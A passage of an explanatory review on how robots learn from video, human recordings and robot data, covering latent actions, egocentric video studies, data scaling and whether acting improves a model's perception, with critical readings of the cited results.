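where μ measures the friction between skin and lid. Say the lid is 7 centimetres across and needs a torque of 3 newton-metres. If it is dry, with μ = 0.5, the thumb and finger must each press with about 86 newtons. If it is wet, with μ = 0.25, they need about 171. The two grips look almost the same on film. A person feels the lid slipping and squeezes harder, and the camera does not record that feeling. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar point about picking up a coffee mug in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). He lists the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup, and considers all this much harder than predicting the next word.

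Video also doesn't show what would have happened if the person had acted differently. If someone opens a jar on the first try, the video gives no evidence about whether a weaker grip would have worked. People also choose their actions for reasons that the camera may miss. They tend to run hot water over a lid only when it is stuck, so videos with hot water may also show longer struggles. A model could wrongly learn from them that hot water makes jars harder to open. A robot could measure the water's actual effect by using it on some jars, chosen at random, and not on others.

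### Guessing the missing actions

If a small part of the video comes with recorded actions, a model can estimate the rest.

1. Developers record some people or robots together with their exact commands.
2. They train an inverse dynamics model, which takes the frames before and after a moment and outputs the action that came between them.
3. They run this model on unlabelled video, which gives every moment an estimated action.
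4. They train a policy, a model that chooses actions, on the result.

In 2022, OpenAI's VPT trained an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action taken between video frames, on about 2,000 hours of recorded Minecraft play. It then used the model to label about 70,000 hours of online video with actions. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one because the model also receives the frames that show the result. But Minecraft players all use the same keyboard and mouse commands, while a human hand and a robot gripper have no commands in common, so an inverse dynamics model trained on a robot can't simply label films of people.

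Latent actions avoid the need for labels at this stage. In *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023), one network receives several past frames and the next frame, and outputs a code z. A second network receives only the past frames and z, and has to predict the next frame. If o′ is the next frame and ô′ the prediction, the two networks train together to reduce

L = ‖ô′ − o′‖².

The code has to be small, or the first network could copy the whole next frame into it. The system therefore has a limited set of codes and must reuse them in different situations. One code might come to stand for a lid turning anticlockwise.

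*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses for latent action codes. A world model such as Genie can take them as input, so that choosing a code changes what happens in the generated scene. Robot developers can also train a policy to predict the codes from video, then adapt it to real commands with a small set of labelled examples, as in LAPA.

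Even an ideal latent action encodes only what changes between frames. When someone tightens their grip on a lid that doesn't move, the frames barely change, so the code will be almost the same as for doing nothing. If the lid then turns, the code will describe the turn but not the squeeze that made it possible.

### When the code records the camera instead of the hand

Real latent actions can also fail to capture visible movements. Zhang and colleagues studied this with a simplified model in which each frame o changes for two reasons:

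o′ = o + q + ε.

Here q is the effect of the person's or robot's action, and ε is everything else, such as a shaking camera or someone walking past. Both networks are also linear. If the changes are unrelated to the current frame, training amounts to principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The code therefore records the largest changes, whatever caused them.

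For example, suppose the code can hold only one number, the hand's movement has a variance of 1 and the camera's has a variance of 4. Recording the hand leaves an error of 4 and recording the camera leaves an error of 1, so training favours the camera. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues show the same pattern. The code captured the action first when unrelated changes were half as large as the action's effects, but it captured the unrelated changes first when they were twice as large, and in that case no code size excluded them. Random noise spread evenly over the data did little harm.

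This is a serious problem for first-person video, because the whole picture shifts whenever the wearer's head turns. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, note that latent actions trained on such video tend to encode the camera's motion. They also tested how much LAPA's code copies from the next frame, using paired videos of different-looking robots making the same movement. They computed a code from robot A's current frame and robot B's next frame, then had LAPA use it to predict A's next frame. If the code contained only the movement, the prediction should have shown robot A, but it looked like robot B. Compared with normal predictions, the squared error was roughly five times as high against A's true next frame, but only about 1.5 times as high against B's.

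Skilled demonstrations cause a different problem. If people always do the same thing in the same situation, the second network can predict the result from the current frame alone, so the code need not record the action. In the simulations, the more predictable the demonstrator was, the less information about the actions the code contained. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding more exploratory recordings, but instructional videos mostly show skilled people.

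A few action labels help a lot. In one of the simulations, labeling 1% of the data was enough to make the code follow the action despite strong unrelated changes. Lee and colleagues explain why several other remedies work, such as filming the same movement from different viewpoints or replacing pixels with the features of DINOv2, which respond less to background clutter. Another remedy is to make the code predict optical flow, the apparent motion of each point in the image. This seems less suited to head-mounted cameras, because turning the camera makes everything appear to move. Most of the theory in both papers assumes linear networks, but Lee and colleagues also report improvements with ordinary neural networks on real robot data.

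### Adding a little robot data to a video model

Developers can also leave the actions in internet video unlabelled and train a model on actions only with robot data. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) froze the video encoder described earlier and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. They call these recordings unlabelled because they did not use information about the task or whether the robot succeeded. But each frame comes with the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it is open, and the changes in these seven numbers between frames serve as the actions. The predictor learns to predict the encoder's next vectors from the current ones and a given action.

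The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, controls a robot arm by planning towards a photograph of the goal, much like the navigation planner described earlier. The robot carries out only the first action of the best plan, then takes a new picture and plans again. The training data included failed attempts, so the model could learn the results of wrong movements, which polished human videos seldom show.

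Assran and colleagues used the model on robot arms in two laboratories absent from its training data. It brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of its target, and could grasp objects and put them down elsewhere. But for picking up and placing an object, people had to supply two photographs of intermediate stages as well as one of the finished result, so they had already divided the task into steps. The arms were also the same type as the one in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that a video model can learn one robot's controls from little data, but not that it can work out how to do an unfamiliar task.

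DreamZero, a 2026 model from NVIDIA, starts from a video generator instead. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, divide the robot's problem into two parts:

p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) × p(actions | past, video).

The first part is predicting how the scene will look as the robot does the task, which is close to what the generator already does. The second is inverse dynamics, finding the commands that would make the scene unfold that way. One network learns both from about 500 hours of teleoperation. After each short burst of movement, real camera frames replace the predicted ones, so errors in the generated video do not accumulate.

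The main comparison was between DreamZero and vision-language-action models that had already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. These models also trained on the same robot data as DreamZero, and all the tests used unfamiliar places and objects. The scores are the average share of each task that the robot completed.

| Robot and tasks | DreamZero | Best vision-language-action model |
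|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, tasks in the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks such as ironing or untying shoelaces | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, new tasks | 49% | 33% |

These differences are large, but partial credit inflates the scores. On the Franka arm, DreamZero finished only 22.5% of the new tasks, compared with 12.5% for the best rival.

Vision-language-action models without the extra robot data completed less than 1% of the new AgiBot tasks, on average. This suggests that DreamZero learned something from internet video that the other models did not learn from captioned pictures. But DreamZero also learned to predict the video in the robot recordings, while the other models learned only the actions. Researchers would have to train the same network without the internet video to separate the two effects.

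DreamZero can also be trained on video with no recorded actions. Ye and colleagues filmed people doing nine of the new tasks for a total of 12 minutes, then trained the model further on this video and the original robot data. Its average score on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, with standard errors of 7.6 and 10.4 points. If the two scores were independent, the 16-point gain would have a standard error of about 13 points, so it could be due to chance. The video also showed exactly the tasks in the test, which random internet video seldom would.

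Most of DreamZero's failures began when it predicted the wrong video, and the robot then did what the video showed. Better video models should therefore lead to better robots, at least for movements a camera can capture. Ye and colleagues expect more trouble with tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

### Learning from cameras on people's heads

Some of the best results come from specially recorded human video rather than ordinary footage. People wear a camera on their head, and software estimates how the camera moved and where each part of the hand was. EgoDex contains 829 hours of such recordings, made with a headset that tracks every finger joint. Another collection, EgoVerse, has 1,362 hours from 240 scenes, according to *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026). These recordings are not entirely action-free, because they include the path of the hand, but they still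 lack the forces it applies.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested whether such recordings could teach a robot something missing from its own data. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 14 hours of human video for four tasks. They treated the person as another kind of robot, with hand movements standing in for gripper movements, and trained the company's π0.5 model on equal shares of the human video and robot data from similar tasks.

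| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack in an unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy the top of a dresser in an unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table that has new kinds of object on it | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs into two cartons by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg result shows most clearly what the robot learned from human video. The robot could already pick up an egg and put it in a carton, but it chose the carton more or less at random until it learned the sorting rule from the video. Some knowledge of movement transferred too, because in the two tidying tasks the robot did best when it used human data both to choose the next step and to control its arms. But Kareer and colleagues could not reliably estimate how far a person's hand was open while it held something, so the model learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone. The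 experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether video can teach a robot how to grip.

The gains also depended on earlier training with robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions of the model that had trained on less varied robot data. Human video didn't help models that had trained on no robot data or on only a quarter of the variety. It helped substantially when they had trained on three quarters or more, and data from other types of robot increased the benefit further.

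In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used far more human video and much less robot data. They first trained their model on 20,854 hours of first-person recordings from homes, shops and workshops, converting the estimated finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. To measure the effect of the amount of video, they trained separate models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, then trained each model on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, usually 100 per task. As the hours of video increased, the average share of a task completed rose from 30% to 71%.

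The error in predicting human hand movements fell steadily as well. The paper gives the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D,

with D in hours. That can't be right as printed, because the error would be negative above about 3,000 hours. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, and the error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000. Zheng and colleagues report no sign of diminishing returns. But a logarithm has diminishing returns built in, since each further reduction of about 0.002 requires twice as much video as the last.

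One of the five tasks was unscrewing a bottle cap, which is close to opening a jar. In a harder version, the model got only one robot demonstration for each of three water bottles, along with 100 human demonstrations. It scored 0.55 out of 1, and 0.88 on folding a shirt under similar conditions. The model had gone through an extra stage of training on about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, made with matching cameras and similar tasks. Models that skipped either this stage or training on the large human collection failed.

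Yuan, Guo and colleagues (November 2026) found much smaller benefits in *EgoStudy*. They kept about 354 hours of robot data fixed, 81 of them simulated, and varied the human video from 1% to 100% of 1,853 hours. They tested both a vision-language-action model and a model that, like DreamZero, predicts video and actions together.

| Change from 1% to 100% of the human video | Vision-language-action model | Video-and-action model |
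|---|---|---|
| Error in wrist position, real robot | −20.2% | −18.8% |
| Error in wrist position, simulated robot | −14.6% | −9.6% |
| Error in wrist rotation and finger position | No consistent fall | No consistent fall |
| Success on simulated tasks | 38.3% → 43.8% | 39.6% → 45.4% |

Each success rate comes from 240 trials, so a difference of 5 or 6 points could be due to chance, although both models improved. The finger result matters more for the jar. With a hundred times as much human video, the models learned more about where to move the hand but no more about what to do with the fingers.

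Several differences may explain why *EgoScale* found a much larger effect. Yuan and colleagues included hundreds of hours of robot data in every model's training, which left less for human video to add. Their largest human collection was also near the bottom of the range that Zheng and colleagues tested. The two studies also described the fingers differently. Yuan and colleagues used fingertip positions and angles, which Zheng and colleagues had found less reliable than joint angles because small fingertip errors can turn into impossible hand positions. In the *EgoScale* tests, training on wrist movements alone did worst, and the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Finger data therefore helps, at least in the right form and quantity.

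Usable human video is also scarcer than it looks. Yuan and colleagues kept about a tenth of roughly 18,000 hours of raw first-person recordings. They removed clips with poor hand or camera tracking and divided the rest into clips of complete actions with detailed descriptions. Longer uncut recordings gave worse results for the same amount of training.

### Two reasons for doubt

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, made the best-known case against relying on substitutes for robot data in a 2025 essay, *Sporks of AGI*. A spork works as both a spoon and a fork, but not very well as either. Levine thinks human video, simulation and hand-held grippers are similar compromises. He argues that they help only where the same behaviour works for both the substitute and the real robot. As models improve, they can more easily distinguish a human hand from a gripper and learn a separate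 way of acting for each, so less of what they learn from the substitute applies to the robot. Developers could hide the difference, for example by editing the hands out of the video, but this also hides information that the model could use.

The experiment by Kareer, Levine and colleagues seems to count against the prediction that the overlap shrinks. As robot pretraining became more varied, the model's internal vectors for human and robot recordings grew more alike. But this evidence comes from a two-dimensional map of the vectors, which can hide differences that the model still uses. A model may also represent sorting eggs as the same task for humans and robots while still representing their finger movements differently. The experiment is consistent with the rest of Levine's position, that substitutes are useful as a supplement to plenty of real robot data.

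Levine has doubts about the source of the data, but not about the prospects of robots. In Dwarkesh's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine gives 2030 as his median estimate for when robots will be able to run a household on their own. Heater's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, a 2026 podcast summary, presents collecting the right real-world data as one of the main requirements for this progress.

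Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, raised a different objection in a September 2025 essay. He argued that humanoid robots will not become dexterous by learning from videos of people, because human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch that videos do not record. If he is right, more video without touch data will not help, whether it shows people or robots.

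*EgoScale* is evidence against a strong version of this claim. The robot in that study unscrewed caps and used a syringe, and its listed inputs were camera images and joint positions, with no touch sensing. But its robot demonstrations may have contained some information about force, because the recorded commands were target angles for the finger joints. If an operator sends a target that would move the fingers past the bottle's surface, the bottle stops them and they press against it. The command then partly records how hard to squeeze, while human hand tracking records only where the fingers stopped. This could explain why a small amount of robot data is so valuable, though Zheng and colleagues did not test it. An experiment could test this by replacing each target angle with the angle the finger actually reached and checking whether the robot's grip got worse.

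The finger-movement results in *EgoStudy* fit Brooks's view better, but Yuan and colleagues suggest the results stem from differences between human and robot hands and from errors in estimating finger positions. A lack of touch data is unlikely to be the main cause, because the test measured the error in predicted finger positions, not grip quality. Testing Brooks's claim directly would require training two models on the same human recordings, one with touch data and one without, and having both open jars whose lids look the same but differ in tightness.

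Researchers have begun to collect human demonstrations that record touch as well as vision. *Ego2Real* (2026) trains two-handed robots on first-person demonstrations of this kind. It cites *TouchBridge*, another late-2026 project, which uses touch to transfer skills from people to robots.

### How much robot data the successful methods still used

| System | Video or human recordings | Robot data with actions |
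|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Over 1 million hours of internet video | Under 62 hours |
| DreamZero | A generator trained on internet video | About 500 hours, and 30 minutes more for a second robot |
| π0.5 with human video | 14 hours, with hand tracking | A large and varied collection, plus data from similar tasks |
| *EgoScale* | About 20,900 hours, with hand tracking | 4 hours, plus 1 to 100 demonstrations for each task or object |
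| *EgoStudy* | 1,853 hours, with hand tracking | About 354 hours, plus further training on the simulated tasks |

All of these systems used robot data, and although some needed very little, the smallest amounts can be misleading. DreamZero needed only 30 minutes of data to control a second robot because it had already trained on 500 hours from the first, and both robots had two arms with similar grippers. V-JEPA 2-AC needed few hours of robot data partly because it only had to learn how a gripper's movements change the picture, while people supplied the goals.

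Video can completely replace robot data in some cases. Kareer and colleagues cite *Phantom*, a 2025 project that trained robots using only human videos. But they note that such methods tend to be brittle when data is limited, and often depend on engineers to match the human's body or appearance to the robot's. When they do, the engineers' knowledge of the robot substitutes for some of the robot data.

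The table doesn't show how many hours of robot data an hour of human video can replace. To measure that, researchers would have to vary both amounts and find combinations that perform equally well. Kareer and colleagues came closest, by comparing similar amounts of human video and data from the target robot. The two were about equally useful for sorting eggs and tidying a dresser, but the robot data was clearly better for clearing a table. The amount of robot data that an hour of video can replace therefore depends on the task, and it is probably smallest for tasks like the stiff jar, where success depends on a force that the camera can't record.

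Measurements of that force don't have to come from robots, because a person wearing gloves with pressure sensors could record them while opening jars at home. Such recordings would be much easier to collect than teleoperation data, but people would have to make them on purpose, since the video already on the internet doesn't include them.

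## What does training on robots add, and does it improve perception and reasoning?

Robot recordings include the commands that ordinary video lacks, and training on them, or on close substitutes, makes robots better at their tasks. This does not establish that such training also improves a model's perception and reasoning in general. To close the perception gap, training on a task like packing boxes would also have to help a model with other visual tasks, such as counting the mugs in a photograph.

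### How a vision-language-action model works

Most vision-language-action models start from a finished vision-language model, called the backbone. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a model that Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. The model's backbone has about 4 billion parameters. A second network with 860 million parameters, the action expert, turns the backbone's internal vectors into movements.

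1. The backbone takes in images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "pick up the peeler". It can also take in a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
2. The action expert starts from random numbers and uses flow matching to turn them into a sequence of 50 movements in five steps.
3. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, then switches to a newly computed sequence.

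Most of the robots make 50 movements a second, so they get a new plan every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The backbone could instead write out the movements itself as tokens, but this is slow. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model of this kind needs about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. So it can update its plan only 1.3 times a second, compared with 10 times for a similar model with an action expert.

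Training is mostly imitation. The action expert learns by flow matching, as many video generators do, but from a demonstrated sequence of movements a instead of a video. If ω is random noise, a_τ is a mixture of a and ω, and f(a_τ) is the action expert's output, the full penalty is

L = −Σ log p(correct token) + α‖ω − a − f(a_τ)‖².

The first term covers the backbone's token output, such as answers to questions about pictures or a copy of the movements in token form. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), some models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, also reason in words between actions.

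### Does more data make better robots?

The largest published experiments come from the company Generalist. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes models trained on up to 270,000 hours of people's and machines' handling of objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company pretrained models on different amounts of this data, then trained each of them further on 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining reduced the error in predicting the next action on all 16. The error followed a power law,

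L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 21%. Success rates on real robots rose too. Size also mattered, because models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 7 billion continued to benefit from more data.

In April 2026, Generalist introduced GEN-1, trained on over 500,000 hours, and compared it with GEN-0 on three tasks.

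| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns are better evidence about the effect of data because they differ in pretraining. GEN-1 also benefited from new algorithms and reinforcement learning, so its lead over GEN-0 does not show how much the extra hours of data helped.

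Generalist says both base models were also pretrained on data from wearable devices on people, not robots, and that GEN-1 then needed about one hour of robot data per task. These results therefore show the value of recording movement together with images, whether a person or a robot is moving. By August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported 59% success on ten short tasks after a single demonstration and no further training. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%.

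A 99% success rate on selected tasks does not show how well robots do in general. On the simulated benchmark RoboDojo-Sim, the leading model had an average success rate of 36.05% in December 2026, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on every task the company has tried.

Variety in training data can matter more than quantity. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of their robot data, π0.7 did much worse on unfamiliar short tasks than when they removed a random 20%. They also trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry-folding demonstrations, and on all of them. Adding the weaker demonstrations could make a model worse, but performance kept improving when each recording had labels for its speed, quality and mistakes.

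π0.7 also transferred a skill between very different robots. Physical Intelligence had collected laundry-folding data mainly on small, light arms and none on a pair of large industrial arms. The model nevertheless folded shirts with the large arms in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, although people had often tilted the gripper when using the small ones.

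New applications still tend to need their own data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets developers upload recordings and adapt a model to their robots.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg thinks that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but that collecting enough could take a very long time. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, starts from an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperation data he knew of held about one year of recordings, and many robots and operators working together had collected it in under a year. At one year of data per year, matching the vision-language model would take

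100,000 years of data / 1 year of data per year = 100,000 years.

The time needed to collect 100,000 years of data depends heavily on the rate of collection. Goldberg puts the data from his own company, Ambi Robotics, at 22 years in the essay and 200,000 hours in a talk abstract, so one of his years is roughly a calendar year, or 8,760 hours. GEN-0's 270,000 hours are then about 31 years, and GEN-1's 500,000 hours about 57. In late 2025 Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week, or about 59 years of data per year. At that rate, reaching 100,000 years would take about 1,700 years. If the total instead doubled every year from GEN-1's 57 years, it would take about 11 years.

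Goldberg might not count Generalist's hours of data, because Generalist recorded people and he asks for video combined with robot commands. But if an hour of robot data is enough to adapt a model trained on that data to a task, the lack of robot commands matters less than he assumed.

The target of 100,000 years is also uncertain. Nobody has shown that a robot needs as many years of experience as a language model needs of reading. A robot might need less data, because a vision-language-action model inherits much of what its backbone already learned, or more, because small physical errors matter so much. Goldberg distrusts simulated data for handling objects because, he says, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

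Generalist's GEN-0 models were still improving with more data, which suggests that data still limits robotics, even though a section of the company's announcement is headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company has better evidence for the narrower claim that collecting useful data no longer requires a person to steer a robot for every hour of it.

Goldberg proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as geometry and motion planning, so that robots can do paid work now and collect data while doing it. Ambi's machines have sorted over 100 million packages this way, though they still drop a package a few times an hour and need a person's help. In a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he still described a massive shortage of robot data.

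### Robot training can damage general skills

Training on robot data can improve a robot's performance without improving the model's perception, and it can make the model much worse at answering questions about pictures. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that a Qwen3-VL model's score on the POPE test fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after the model was trained only on robot data. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary questions about pictures did not prevent the damage.

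The drop to near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. It doesn't show that the model could no longer recognize objects, because POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, and guessing would get about half of them right. *LangForce* (2026) describes two explanations from earlier work that fit this result. Robot training may overwrite the links between images and words, and the demands of controlling a robot may conflict with those of answering questions.

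Driess and colleagues trace part of the problem to the action expert, which starts with random weights. Its early errors are large and contain little information about the scene, but ordinary training uses them to adjust the backbone as well as the action expert. In one of their examples, a robot told to put a spoon in a bin picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

Freezing the backbone would protect its knowledge, but robots trained that way had a success rate of 0%. Driess and colleagues take this to mean that a backbone trained only on pictures and text does not represent what a robot needs. Their method, knowledge insulation, lets the action expert use the backbone's vectors but stops the expert's errors from changing the backbone. The backbone instead learns about movement by predicting the demonstrated movements as tokens, and it is still trained on pictures and text.

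A newer experiment suggests that insulation also has a drawback. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) trained driving models with and without insulation, and with and without the action tokens. The table shows what changed when they removed the insulation.

| Effect of removing insulation | Backbone learns action tokens | Backbone does not |
|---|---|---|
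| Error in the predicted path | Little difference | About 25% lower |
| Progress along the route in simulated driving | About 17% more | About 40% more |

Removing insulation also improved a robot's handling of objects in simulation, with or without the tokens. The backbone therefore learns something useful from the action expert's errors that it had not learned from pictures and text. This is some of the best evidence that learning to act changes what a model extracts from an image. But what the backbone learns may be specific to steering a car or gripping an object, and better driving does not show that the model would be better at counting or comparing lengths.

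Other methods also try to keep the skills a model already has, which is a much lower standard than improving them. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes movements in ordinary words, so the robot data resembles the backbone's earlier training data. Developers can then train a small set of added weights and leave the rest of the model almost unchanged. In over 800 trials on real robots, the model could still follow instructions in several languages, and it kept its core ability to answer questions about pictures. *LangForce* gets a similar benefit by making the model's actions depend more strongly on the instruction.

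There is clearer evidence that perception helps action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that in two leading designs, the action expert, which generates the robot's movements, receives the scene only through the backbone's vectors. If those vectors do not distinguish a fork from a spoon, the action expert cannot tell them apart either.

GroundingPI, a 2026 model with 4 billion parameters, combines a focus on robots with high scores on visual tests. It learns to mark an object's exact position with a point or a box, even in a cluttered scene. It averaged 73.68% on 34 perception benchmarks, compared with 71.54% for a GPT-6 model, according to an automated summary, Le Fil Robotique's *GroundingPI* (2026). But the summary describes training on images, text and spatial tasks, followed by reinforcement learning, and doesn't mention robot movements. The result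 suggests that practice at locating objects improves perception, and developers could provide that practice without a robot.

### Does perception need self-produced movement?

A famous source of the idea that acting should improve seeing is an experiment with ten pairs of kittens, which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Most of the kittens lived in darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old, and then spent three hours a day in a striped, lit enclosure. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness. Bars and chains carried the other in a small box, so that it moved the same way and saw nearly the same things, but didn't control what it saw.

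After an average of about 30 hours, the walking kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The carried kittens failed these tests. Seeing the scene move was not enough to teach them to guide their bodies by sight.

This experiment gives only limited support to the argument for robot training. The tests measured whether kittens could use sight to control their movements, not whether they could recognise or count things. The carried kittens could follow a moving object with their eyes, and they passed the tests after two days of moving freely in a lit room, so they may have lacked only the connection between what they saw and how their bodies moved. Besides losing control over their movement, they also learned in the box that moving their legs did not change what they saw.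 Richard Walk and colleagues later found that kittens that did not move themselves could still learn to avoid a drop if they had interesting moving things to watch.

Most robot models differ from both kittens. During imitation training, a model receives images together with the commands that produced the movement, so it has information the carried kitten lacked. But a person or another machine chose those commands, and the model cannot try a different one to see what happens.

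π0.7 comes closer to the walking kitten, because its training data includes attempts by earlier Physical Intelligence models, some of them failures. When Ai and colleagues left out the recordings from these attempts, performance fell on all four tasks they tested, especially in successes per hour. Some of the recordings came from specialist models that were already very good at the tasks, though, so π0.7 may have benefited from better examples to copy and not from experience of its own mistakes. The tests also measured success at tasks such as making espresso, which says little about perception.

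### Does acting produce different concepts?

If acting teaches something that text cannot, models that learn by acting might organise words differently from models that learn by reading. Milano and Nolfi (2026) tested this in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*. They trained ten small networks, which started with no knowledge of language, to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a simple grid world. For each of 108 instructions, they found the 15 others with the most similar vectors in the network, then counted how many of those 15 were also among the closest in models trained on text or captioned pictures.

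| Compared with the action network | Overlap in the 15 closest | Same single closest instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Three text models (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) | 68–70% | 4–5% |
| BLIP (captioned pictures) | 66% | 7% |
| BERT (text) | 35% | 2% |
| CLIP (captioned pictures) | 31% | 1% |
| Random vectors | 13% | 1% |

Milano and Nolfi conclude that training on text, vision or action leads models to organise meaning in partly similar ways. If so, acting may add less to a model's concepts than the sensory explanation suggests.

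But the overlap may come from something much simpler. The instructions combine six verb phrases, three objects and six colours, which makes 6 × 3 × 6 = 108. Each instruction therefore shares its verb phrase with 17 others. Suppose that two models group instructions by verb phrase and agree on nothing else. The 15 closest instructions for each model would come from the same 17, and the average overlap would be

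15 / 17 ≈ 88%.

The same two models would agree on the single closest instruction about 6% of the time (1/17), which is close to what the study found for the best matches. Two models could reach such scores by grouping "pick up" instructions together, without agreeing about keys, boxes or colours. The grid world also has no weight, friction or texture, so it leaves out most of what physical experience might teach.

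### Controlling a robot by writing code

General models can also control robots without learning to output movements, by writing programs that call existing tools for finding objects, planning paths and closing a gripper. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation on five tasks: hanging up a tool, packing syringes, fitting gears together, plugging in a USB-C connector and routing a cable. Each model wrote a program, then revised it twice after receiving reports on what had happened.

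| Author of the program | First attempt | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 41% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 48% |
| People | – | 82% |

The best model scored 81%, nearly matching the human-written programs. It did better than they did on the cable (76% against 47%) and much worse on the syringes (45% against 90%). Luck may have contributed to the 81%, because it was the highest of ten results and the same model scored 74% at a higher effort setting.

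These models did not need thousands of hours of robot data, but engineers had written 30 general skills and further task-specific skills for them, and the simulator supplied known objects and a fixed robot. This is close to the mix of learning and conventional engineering that Goldberg, one of the study's authors, recommends. The study does not test whether the programs would work on a real robot.

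Spatial reasoning was one of the main obstacles. In a separate experiment with Opus 5, the researchers varied how the reports described a failed attempt.

| Content of the report | Success after revisions |
|---|---|
| Whether the attempt succeeded | 19% |
| Positions and relations in the coordinates of the whole scene | 30% |
| The same information relative to each object | 40% |
| Also the labelled parts of objects, such as the ring of a wrench | 52% |

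The second and third reports describe the same scene, and a model could calculate one from the other, but Opus 5 often failed to do so. In the syringe task, the robot had to turn a 150-millimetre syringe upright to pass it through a 55-millimetre opening. When the models worked without the task-specific skills, 17 of 19 first programs carried or dropped the syringe lying flat across the opening. A sharper camera image would not have corrected these plans, because the model has to work out that a long object fits through a narrow opening only end first.

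## Is more data enough, or are new architectures needed?

A model that plans to carry a long syringe sideways through a narrow opening may need more examples of objects and openings, or its design may keep it from learning from them.

If data is the limit, scores on visual primitives should rise smoothly as models get more visual training. If architecture is the limit, those scores should level off while scores on questions that depend on knowledge keep rising.

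Most studies vary the number of parameters rather than the amount of visual training, so they test these predictions only indirectly. A larger model's performance could level off because it was trained on too few images, especially since the best ratio of visual data to text seems to grow with model size.

### Do basic abilities gain less from larger models?

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave 230 models 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, which they arranged by the stage of childhood at which people acquire them. Object permanence, the knowledge that hidden things still exist, comes early, while mechanical reasoning comes late. The models are now old, but the pattern in their scores is still informative.

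| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 88.1% | 52.9% | 57.0% |
| Taking another person's viewpoint | 92.0% | 43.1% | 55.2% |
| Intuitive physics | 91.5% | 58.8% | 75.5% |
| Mechanical reasoning | 87.7% | 77.5% | 85.1% |
| Tool use | 91.9% | 96.9% | 98.2% |

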